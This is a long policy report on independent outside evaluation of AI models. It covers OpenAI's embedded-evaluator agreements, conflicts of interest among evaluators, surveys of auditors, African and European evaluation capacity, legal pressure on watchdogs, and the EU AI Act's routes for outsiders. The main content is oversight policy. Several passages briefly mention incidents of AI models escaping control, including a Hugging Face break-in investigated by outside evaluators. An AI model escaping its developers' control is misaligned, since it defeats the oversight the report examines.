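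Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The rule keeps a careless remark from being published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence from the people most likely to know what has gone wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

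Critics compared this with what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The article also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Employees may speak less freely if they know the company will hear about the meeting.

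OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms, because an employee doing the same work would not need the company's permission to talk to a colleague.

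These are first agreements, and later ones may go further. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it negotiates access for its second. That makes the Forum's fourth condition, protection from retaliation, very hard to secure, because OpenAI can end the relationship by not renewing it.

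### The dismissals at OpenAI

By early October OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, in a dispute over information shared with people outside the company. NPR reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. When the November terms came out, Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

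In the company's defense, OpenAI holds secrets that competitors and hostile governments would like to have, and it can't let each employee decide alone what to share, even with people who have good intentions. Employees are still bound by their contracts when an evaluator is in the building. OpenAI also went ahead with four agreements a few weeks later, which suggests it hadn't given up on outside evaluation altogether.

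Evaluators depend on staff who volunteer information. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If people at OpenAI believe that being too helpful to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, whether or not that is why the three lost their jobs. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who talk to them.

### Evaluators' ties to AI companies

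The other dispute is over the evaluators. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum according to Transluce's *Governance*, will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, have adopted the standard too.

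Bak-Coleman thinks the standard has large gaps. Its employment question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the company a month ago, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

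Bak-Coleman describes real cases of ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluated. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not list that earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to OpenAI's own safety document on that model.

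None of this shows that anyone changed a result. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so readers could find out about them despite the checklist's narrow question. But even after disclosure, an evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, and readers can't judge how strong that reason is. METR could have moved the evaluator to another project, though in such a small field it may not have had a replacement with the same skills.

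Ownership raises a similar problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing Anthropic's main rival. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, but wouldn't bar the assessment. The announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

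OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire is said to have declined because it thought it could do more good on its own, which suggests good motives. He also thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

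Bak-Coleman also objects that the Forum's members have many ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two, and that AEF-1 doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. This objection is hard for evaluators to answer, because turning down money from AI companies makes them more dependent on donors, and many of the people who know how to inspect these models learned to do it at the companies that build them.

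The evaluators do accept the principle. The Forum's letter calls for evaluators to reduce their conflicts of interest as well as disclose them, Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Many of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found would be easy to close. The checklist could cover the past four years and job offers, and it could treat a competitor's stake like the company's own. Even with those changes, the company under evaluation would still decide on the next invitation.

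## Who can do this work: surveys of skills, money and pressure

Outside evaluation of AI is a small field, and nobody has a full count of the people in it. Since 2022, several research teams have surveyed and interviewed outside testers and catalogued what they produce. These studies are better evidence of what testers lack than of how many there are, because each team started with the people and papers it could easily find.

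### Early surveys of auditors

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing AI, and 152 people answered their survey. Only 56 of the 152 had taken part in an audit. Twelve said they audited their own employer's systems, 16 worked under contract and 11 were independent.

The auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. Four out of five had recommended changes that the company never made. Half of the independent auditors lacked access to data or technical details they needed, while none of the companies' own auditors did. The survey included 11 independent auditors, so half is five or six people at most.

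Auditors also seldom showed their own work. Most said they favoured publishing at least some results, but when the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, only four linked to any results. Some said client confidentiality prevented them from publishing. Only 7 percent used a standard framework, so it would be hard to compare auditors' findings. The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, and 90 of the replies came from the United States. Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each.

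*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, with work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and governments. The academic papers often had no clear effect. Only 14 percent of the abstracts about specific products or models used the word "accountability", and few authors demanded a concrete change. Campaigners and journalists could more often point to a lawsuit won or a system withdrawn. For example, Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped to get an algorithm for grading A-level exams scrapped.

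That comparison is probably too hard on academics. Birhane and colleagues collected academic papers systematically but chose prominent examples from the other fields, which are prominent partly because they worked. They also acknowledge that an academic paper's influence can take years to appear. But an academic who publishes a finding and moves on leaves somebody else to press the company about it.

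Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. About half of the tools (194) helped auditors choose or manage standards, and 126 helped them measure how a system performed. Only 45 helped anyone discover harms, and just 13 gave auditors access to a company's private data or models. Auditors therefore had far more tools for checking conformity than for identifying risks. Many auditors adapted existing tools or built their own.

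The catalogue ends in September 2023. AI agents can now write much of this software quickly, so missing tools are probably a smaller problem than they were. Missing data is as big a problem as ever, because writing software doesn't give outsiders access to a company's records.

### Which harms get attention

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders publish about seven social effects of AI models: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, environmental damage, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic for how much detail it gave.

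Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies averaged 2.64, but this gap exaggerates the outsiders' advantage. A developer's report could score zero on every topic it left out. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on each topic, and a paper about bias will describe its bias test in detail. The scores also measure how much a report explained, which may have little to do with how good the test was.

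Developers and outsiders both gave most attention to sensitive content such as hate speech, which can embarrass a company and is fairly easy to measure. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports included anything on the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject. An outsider can test a chatbot for bias with an ordinary account, but can't learn from its answers how many labellers the company hired, where, or what it paid them.

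Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta had averaged 2.75 out of 3 on this topic, so detailed reporting is possible, but Anthropic and Mistral averaged zero. One developer told the researchers that companies now avoid the subject because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers interviewed only ten people, but the interviews fit the pattern in the documents.

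Outsiders mostly tested American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this to popularity, though they also favoured well-known models when choosing their own sample. Testing the most widely used models makes sense, but a less popular model could still do a lot of harm in a country whose schools or hospitals rely on it.

The study left out tests of subjects such as biological weapons, so it can't settle outsiders' disagreement over which dangers deserve the most effort. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) warn European officials and funders in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* that groups concerned with "existential" risks are drawing attention away from harms that people already suffer. That may be true of politicians' time, but it is less obviously true of money, because a donor who pays for research on biological weapons wouldn't necessarily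 have given the same sum to a migrants' rights group.

### Who controls an evaluation

Taking part in a test is different from being able to run one. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a way to tell these apart. They ask about four things:

- Power: who decides what to test and how to score it ("design authority"), and who controls the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs ("infrastructure authority")?
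- Access: who may use those resources, for how long and on what terms, and can the evaluators run the models themselves?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous enough, and does it fit the place where people will use the system?
- Independence: can the evaluators choose what to test, publish the results, and repeat the test later without anyone's approval?

Design authority has two levels. One is writing the test questions, and the other is deciding what counts as harm and how to score the answers. A team may have both powers, either one alone, or neither, which makes four possible arrangements.

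| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluators control at least part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Others control the design | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |
| The evaluators control the design | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |

Adan and colleagues applied this test to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025, which they selected from more than 200 sources. The last column shows how much independence the African participants had.

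| Arrangement | Project | Infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | International multilingual test: Kenya's AI Safety Institute marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili | Singapore's platform | None |
| Extractive collaboration | International test of AI agents: Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks | Singapore's platform | Minimal |
| Extractive collaboration | Georgia Tech and Google: test of medical chatbots' knowledge of African herbal remedies | Outside Africa | Not assessed |
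| Extractive collaboration | University of Barcelona: test of an ultrasound model on scans from five African countries | In Spain | Not assessed |
| Dependent innovation | Uhura: two English tests translated into six African languages | Company interfaces and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| Dependent innovation | AfroBench: tests in 64 African languages | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| Dependent innovation | IrokoBench: three tests translated into 17 African languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |
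| Dependent innovation | Qhala: critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark | None used | Critique only |
| Dependent innovation | Rwandan-led review of AI in African universities | None used | Analysis only |
| Constrained independence | Lelapa AI: small language model for five African languages | Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Constrained independence | Sunbird AI: speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Foundation grant | High |
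| Constrained independence | SAfriSenti: sentiment in tweets in Southern African languages | University computers and paid cloud services | High |

No project that controlled only the design got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their coding also looks inconsistent. They say that free credits from a company should count as partial control of infrastructure, and they treat Lelapa AI's Microsoft credits that way, but they class AfroBench's credits as outside control. Reclassifying AfroBench wouldn't change its independence rating, though.

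The two projects with high independence had the advantage of not needing the goodwill of a big chatbot company. Sunbird tested speech models that it had trained itself, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing multilingual models. Uhura's team, by contrast, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It relied on free credits from OpenAI, where several of its co-authors worked.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make researchers reapply for these credits for each project, and neither publishes its rules on what researchers may say about the results. Adan and colleagues describe no case of a company cutting off credits after an unfavorable result. But a team that can't count on more credits can't promise to test the next version of a model, and it may word its criticism more cautiously.

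Computing power was not always the obstacle. The Barcelona team did its work on a single consumer graphics card, and SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. Ten clinicians and researchers at African institutions co-authored the Barcelona study, but their credited role was collecting images. They lacked opportunities to design and analyse the test, which more computing power would not have given them.

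### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues recorded who did what in three exercises by a network of government AI safety institutes, to find out whether the same division of labour appears among richer countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom did so in all three.

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In February 2025 its institute marked and analysed Kiswahili answers. In July it was one of only two institutes outside the leadership to contribute new tasks, writing ten on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Kenyan staff co-authored both reports, but the published records do not show Kenya running a model in either exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, using its own scoring instructions.

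Poverty alone doesn't explain this, because Canada doesn't appear to have run any models either. Both countries may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis. Having one institute run everything on one platform also makes sense, since the results are easier to compare. But if a company later updates its model, nothing in the records shows that Kenya would have the means, or even the right, to rerun its own fraud tasks.

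The European Union's AI Office had nearly the opposite role in July 2025, when it ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. This was the study's only clear example of "execution without design". Running such tests is useful practice for the office, which can now evaluate models itself, but the office will also have to decide what to test.

Automated scoring also worked poorly in some languages during the exercises. In July, AI models scored many of the answers and disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least say over the instrument. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya had no control over the scoring.

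However, their own data show that being a leader doesn't guarantee good automated scoring in a country's language. Japan was one of the leaders in the February exercise, yet the automated scorer did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with humans 18.9 percent of the time. Whatever the cause, a regulator that relied on automated scores alone could badly misjudge how safe a chatbot is for Kiswahili speakers, and it would need native speakers to discover the mistake.

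### Money and skills in Europe

European campaign groups have more resources than most of the African teams, but they too depend on temporary funding. Much of what is known about them comes from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools donations from foundations and passes them on as grants. The fund's *Closing the expertise gap* argues that Europe's technology laws rely on campaign groups to investigate products and gather evidence, yet too few have the technical skills to do so.

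The Fund's reports have described much the same shortage for years. In *How to Fund Public Interest Work around AI in Europe?* (2021), published when the organisation was called the European AI Fund, interviewees most often asked for more investigators and more people who could take test cases to court. For the European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023), nine groups that had worked on the AI Act rated their readiness for the next stage. Only one thought it had the skills. On funding, four said they were somewhat ready and five said they weren't ready at all. By 2024 the Act was law, and Iwańska and colleagues listed new tasks that needed technical skills many groups didn't have, such as searching the EU's public register for systems that companies had wrongly declared exempt.

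Nine groups is a small sample, and groups that depend on grants have a reason to say they need more money. The number of applications is stronger evidence. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that 325 organisations or teams applied for its grants to hold people accountable for misusing AI, and 15 received one. About three-quarters of the applicants were social justice groups rather than technology specialists. These groups may know who is being harmed but still need help to prove that an algorithm caused the harm.

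The grants are small by industry standards. The European AI & Society Fund gave Access Now, an international digital-rights group, €147,752 for the 18 months to December 2025. That is about €98,500 a year, roughly what the AI Office offers one senior technical recruit. Access Now was to spend it on work on the AI Act and other laws, and on coalition work about AI and migration.

The Centre for Future Generations, which published *Strength in small numbers*, compares the Fund's spending with lobbying. It reports that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, while the Fund spent about €4 million in 2025 and €13.6 million since 2020. (The Fund's own figure of €2.4 million for 2025 covers only new funding.) The comparison makes the imbalance look somewhat larger than it is, because the lobbying covers all digital policy and the Fund is only one donor, though the largest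 dedicated to this field in Europe. A group that tests chatbots also needs only enough money to pay a few specialists for several years, not a budget as large as the lobbyists'.

Few donors offer that. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), two-thirds of the Fund's grantees also received money from at least one of the foundations behind it. They relied especially on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. A group with several grants may therefore seem to have independent sources of income even though the same few boards could end most of them. Some grantees were already worried about strategy reviews at these foundations. The Fund had 17 partners in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*, but having more partners in one pool helps grantees only if those partners don't all change their priorities at the same time.

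The Global Disinformation Index (2026), a British non-profit that rates news sites for disinformation risk, says that short EU grants prevent watchdogs from building lasting expertise. A specialist who learns to test one generation of models on a one-year project may leave before the next one arrives.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred the index's co-founder, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans from the country. The others were Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH); the two heads of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints.

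The government was objecting to their work on social media, and AI was at most a side issue. But some of the same groups also test chatbots, and CCDH was about to count Grok's sexualised images. Ahmed, a legal permanent resident of the United States, sued, and within two days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The ban didn't stop CCDH from publishing its Grok count four weeks later, but a smaller group whose director faced deportation might have had to drop all its other work.

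X Corp, which runs the social network X, had already sued CCDH in July 2023 over reports of hate speech on the platform. X said CCDH had broken X's terms of service in collecting data and had used misleading research to scare off advertisers, costing X tens of millions of dollars. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case and found that X had sued to punish CCDH for its criticism. X appealed. Companies can have real reasons to restrict automated data collection, such as protecting users' privacy, but X also claimed damages for what advertisers did after reading the reports.

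OpenAI used its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas, among them the Midas Project and Encode, which had campaigned for California's AI safety law. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. He noted that Encode had filed a court brief supporting part of Musk's case.

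That was a fair question to ask Encode, but its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI also asked for his private messages about the California law, which had little to do with Musk's case. He refused to hand them over and said OpenAI never replied to his objection. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, denied taking money from Musk and said insurers were unwilling to cover his group because of the dispute. Four months later, the Midas Project nonetheless accused OpenAI of breaking the same California law.

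The clearest loss was the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel had found the abuse images in LAION-5B. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding it down. Its founding director had already left, and the university did not renew the contracts of several other staff. Republican members of Congress had investigated the observatory, saying its research on election rumours had helped the government censor conservatives. It had also faced lawsuits that reportedly cost Stanford millions of dollars to defend.

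Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out and the child safety work would continue. Outside pressure and the loss of funding could both have contributed, since a university has less reason to seek new funding for a project that keeps getting it sued. Other institutions will have noticed the legal costs, whatever the main cause.

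Most pressure is less well documented than a court case. The European AI & Society Fund says many public-interest groups face surveillance and digital attacks, and that some have had their offices raided, but it doesn't name the groups or say who was responsible. In 2025, 29 of its grantees applied for its €5,000 grants for training and wellbeing. One in five of those requests was about the wellbeing of individual staff.

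Pressure may also reach funders. In Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap*, Claudio Cesarano, who manages grants at the foundation, says the hostility of the US administration and some technology companies to Europe's laws might put funders off. Foundations don't announce the grants they decide against, so nobody can say how often this hostility has deterred them.

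## What the law lets outsiders do

Outsiders who can pay for their work and survive a lawsuit still need someone with legal power to act on what they find. The EU's AI Act creates several ways to reach the AI Office, but a campaign group that thinks a company has broken the Act's rules on general-purpose models has no formal right to complain.

| Route under the AI Act | Who can use it | What the Commission must do | Use by early December 2026 |
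|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about an AI product (Article 85) | Anyone | Take the complaint into account | Open since the summer; no public count |
| Complaint about a model (Article 89) | Companies that build on the model | Hear the complainant before closing a case that the complaint started | Open since the summer; no public count |
| Advisory forum (Article 67) | 174 appointed members | Consult the forum on requests for standards | Two meetings; first topics under discussion |
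| Alert about a model (Articles 68 and 90) | A majority of the 60-member scientific panel | Nothing, though it may investigate | No alert announced |
| Evaluation of a model by outside experts (Article 92) | Experts the Commission appoints | Specify the access that the provider must give | No appointment announced |

### Complaints about products and about models

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints from individuals and organisations. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, lists public interest organisations among those who can use it. The complaint must concern a finished AI product that the AI Office supervises directly. These include products that run on their maker's own models, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Complaints about most other products go to national authorities.

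The tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. A group can therefore use it to complain that a chatbot uses a banned manipulative technique, but not that the company failed to assess the risk of manipulation.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that only "downstream providers", the companies that build products on somebody else's model, can complain about those duties. This restriction makes some sense, because these companies are entitled to technical information about the model and so know when it is missing, and a small office has fewer complaints to sort. But they also depend on the company they would accuse. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that complainants must give their names, that the accused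 company can get access to the file, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file.

People with a professional connection to a provider have the safer option of reporting violations anonymously, including violations of the model rules, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

A complaint under Article 85 doesn't oblige the AI Office to investigate or reach a decision. Under the GDPR, noyb and the people it represents can take a data protection authority to court for failing to handle a complaint, but the AI Act has no similar clause.

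### The advisory forum

The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The forum prepares opinions when either body asks, and its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

Civil-society groups doubt that it does. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, about a fifth. ECNL, which defends civic freedoms and has a staff member on the forum, treats those 36 as the groups that represent rights and the public interest. This is a rough measure, because an industry association can also be a non-profit, and a university researcher may have no commercial interest.

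The forum also started late. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office for a timetable, as EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) reports. The Commission named the members on 1 June, nine months after applications had closed. ECNL says that by then the forum had missed the chance to advise on the guidelines for high-risk systems and on the law that amended the Act in July.

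At its second meeting, on 16 November, the forum adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. Uuk reports that members also discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. The forum may well influence general guidance on such subjects, but it isn't set up to handle an accusation against one company.

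### The scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about an individual model if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for the Act's strictest duties. An alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60, according to Springlex (2025), a site that reproduces EU legislation.

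The Commission could receive an alert and do nothing, because the binding text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, provides only that it "may" use its powers. The law's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, goes further and describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations.

The panel has so far mostly given advice. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office was already looking into those incidents, so an alert would have added little. The panel's power to issue alerts will be better tested when it is worried about a model that the Commission isn't worried about.

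The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* lists mostly academics, but also Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research. Few people know more about how AI companies work internally. The two may also have learned things at OpenAI that their agreements with the company prevent them from telling the panel. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see such ties.

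### Experts with the Commission's powers

Outsiders get by far the deepest access when the European Commission appoints them to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, as well as "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

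This is more than OpenAI gave any of its four evaluators in November, and a company that refuses to provide it can be fined. But an appointed expert works for the Commission and must keep the company's secrets, and the Commission decides what to evaluate. The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) compares this with the rules at the EU's medicines agency, which looks back three years at jobs in the industry, and its food safety authority, which asks experts about the previous five years.

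A strict rule could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, including those who have just spent months inside OpenAI. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, acknowledges this problem and has proposed a compromise. Until August 2028, only current ties would count against an expert. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify the expert. This seems sensible as long as there are more independent evaluators by then.

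The institute's feedback, sent in April, made other requests that would have helped outsiders. The final rules meet only some of them.

| Request | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Experts must declare their interests | Included |
| The Commission must dismiss an expert who loses independence | The Commission may do so |
| Experts can't work for a provider for 12 months afterwards | Not included |
| The Commission publishes a summary of each evaluation's findings | Not included |
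| Civil society and researchers can formally submit evidence during a case | Not included |
| The Commission treats a downstream complainant's identity as confidential | No specific rule, though the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially |

The missing summaries matter most because, without them, outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office examined a model well or found the problem they had warned about. A summary could leave out trade secrets and still state what the evaluators tested and what they concluded.

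Industry also got only some of what it wanted. Companies now have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft described by PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). But the Commission can still temporarily block a model in an emergency before opening formal proceedings. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, had argued that this went beyond the AI Act and gave companies no right to be heard first.

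A second set of rules, for cases about AI products, was still in draft in October. Rijo reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

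### How a campaign group's finding can stall

Suppose a campaign group finds that a new model is very good at manipulating people over long conversations, but finds no mention of a test for this in the provider's published safety report. The group suspects that the provider has broken its duty to assess systemic risks.

The group first tries the complaint tool but finds that it doesn't cover that duty. The group could instead complain about the chatbot under the Act's ban on manipulative AI, but it would need evidence that the chatbot distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A gap in a safety report would not be enough to show this.

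Next, the group looks for a downstream company to make the complaint. A company that sells a tutoring service built on the model would be eligible, but it has little reason to start a dispute with its supplier. The group might try to qualify by releasing a simple product that runs on the model. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that.

The group can also write to members of the scientific panel. Even if 31 of them agree to send an alert, the Commission can decide not to investigate. If it does investigate, the group has no right to see the file or to comment before the Commission closes the case. Under the July rules, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case also agrees that the accused company may get access to them, usually through outside lawyers and experts who must keep them confidential.

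Approved consumer organisations can also go to court, because the AI Act is on the list of laws they can enforce through collective lawsuits under a 2020 EU directive. But they would have to show that the breach harms or may harm consumers, pay for the case and argue about a model they can't inspect.

The group's best option may be to publish its findings and email them to the AI Office. Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024) shows that the office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor model providers, and it does not have to wait for a formal complaint. A well-documented report could lead to a request for information within weeks. The office could also not reply, and the group would have no way to challenge that. The office is small and has good reason to avoid a duty to answer everyone, but it could promise a short reply to groups whose evidence meets a published standard.

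### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice make more specific promises to outsiders. In addition to their own tests, they have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the Code's full risk assessment.
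- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company initially decides whether either exception applies. The first exception avoids repeating expensive tests on a minor update, but it relies on the company's own comparison of the two models. The second could apply fairly often while there are so few evaluators, particularly if a company offers terms that good evaluators refuse.

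After release, signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These publication terms are better than those some evaluators got at OpenAI in November, but they cover models on the market, not the internal research models that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

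The AI Office is working out which evaluators should count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 it presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as evaluators free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's *Call for participants* also asks for expert advice on embedded evaluations. The scoring system could matter more than the Code's wording, because a company that hired a low-scoring evaluator would find it harder to claim it had kept its promise.

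### Data access for researchers

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, lets researchers apply for companies' internal data. Under Article 40, they can apply to a platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections.

The researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves them as "vetted researchers", the platform has to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously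 endanger security or trade secrets. A separate rule, which non-profit groups can also use, covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts.

Under the AI Act, the Commission and its appointed experts can demand access to a model, but academics and campaign groups can't. They still depend on testing models from the outside, chats that users donate, or the company's goodwill.

That gap narrowed for ChatGPT in August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The DSA's additional duties start four months after a designation, so researchers should be able to apply for ChatGPT data from around December. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the label odd and explains that ChatGPT qualifies because it now includes search functions, while the DSA has no category for very large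 AI services. A chatbot without enough search users could be just as risky and still not be covered by the law.

Researchers may also not get the data they want. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that the DSA never defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by offering only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. For ChatGPT, a table of how many people asked about each topic would be far less useful than the conversations. But OpenAI would have a stronger reason to withhold conversations than X has to withhold public posts, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post publicly.

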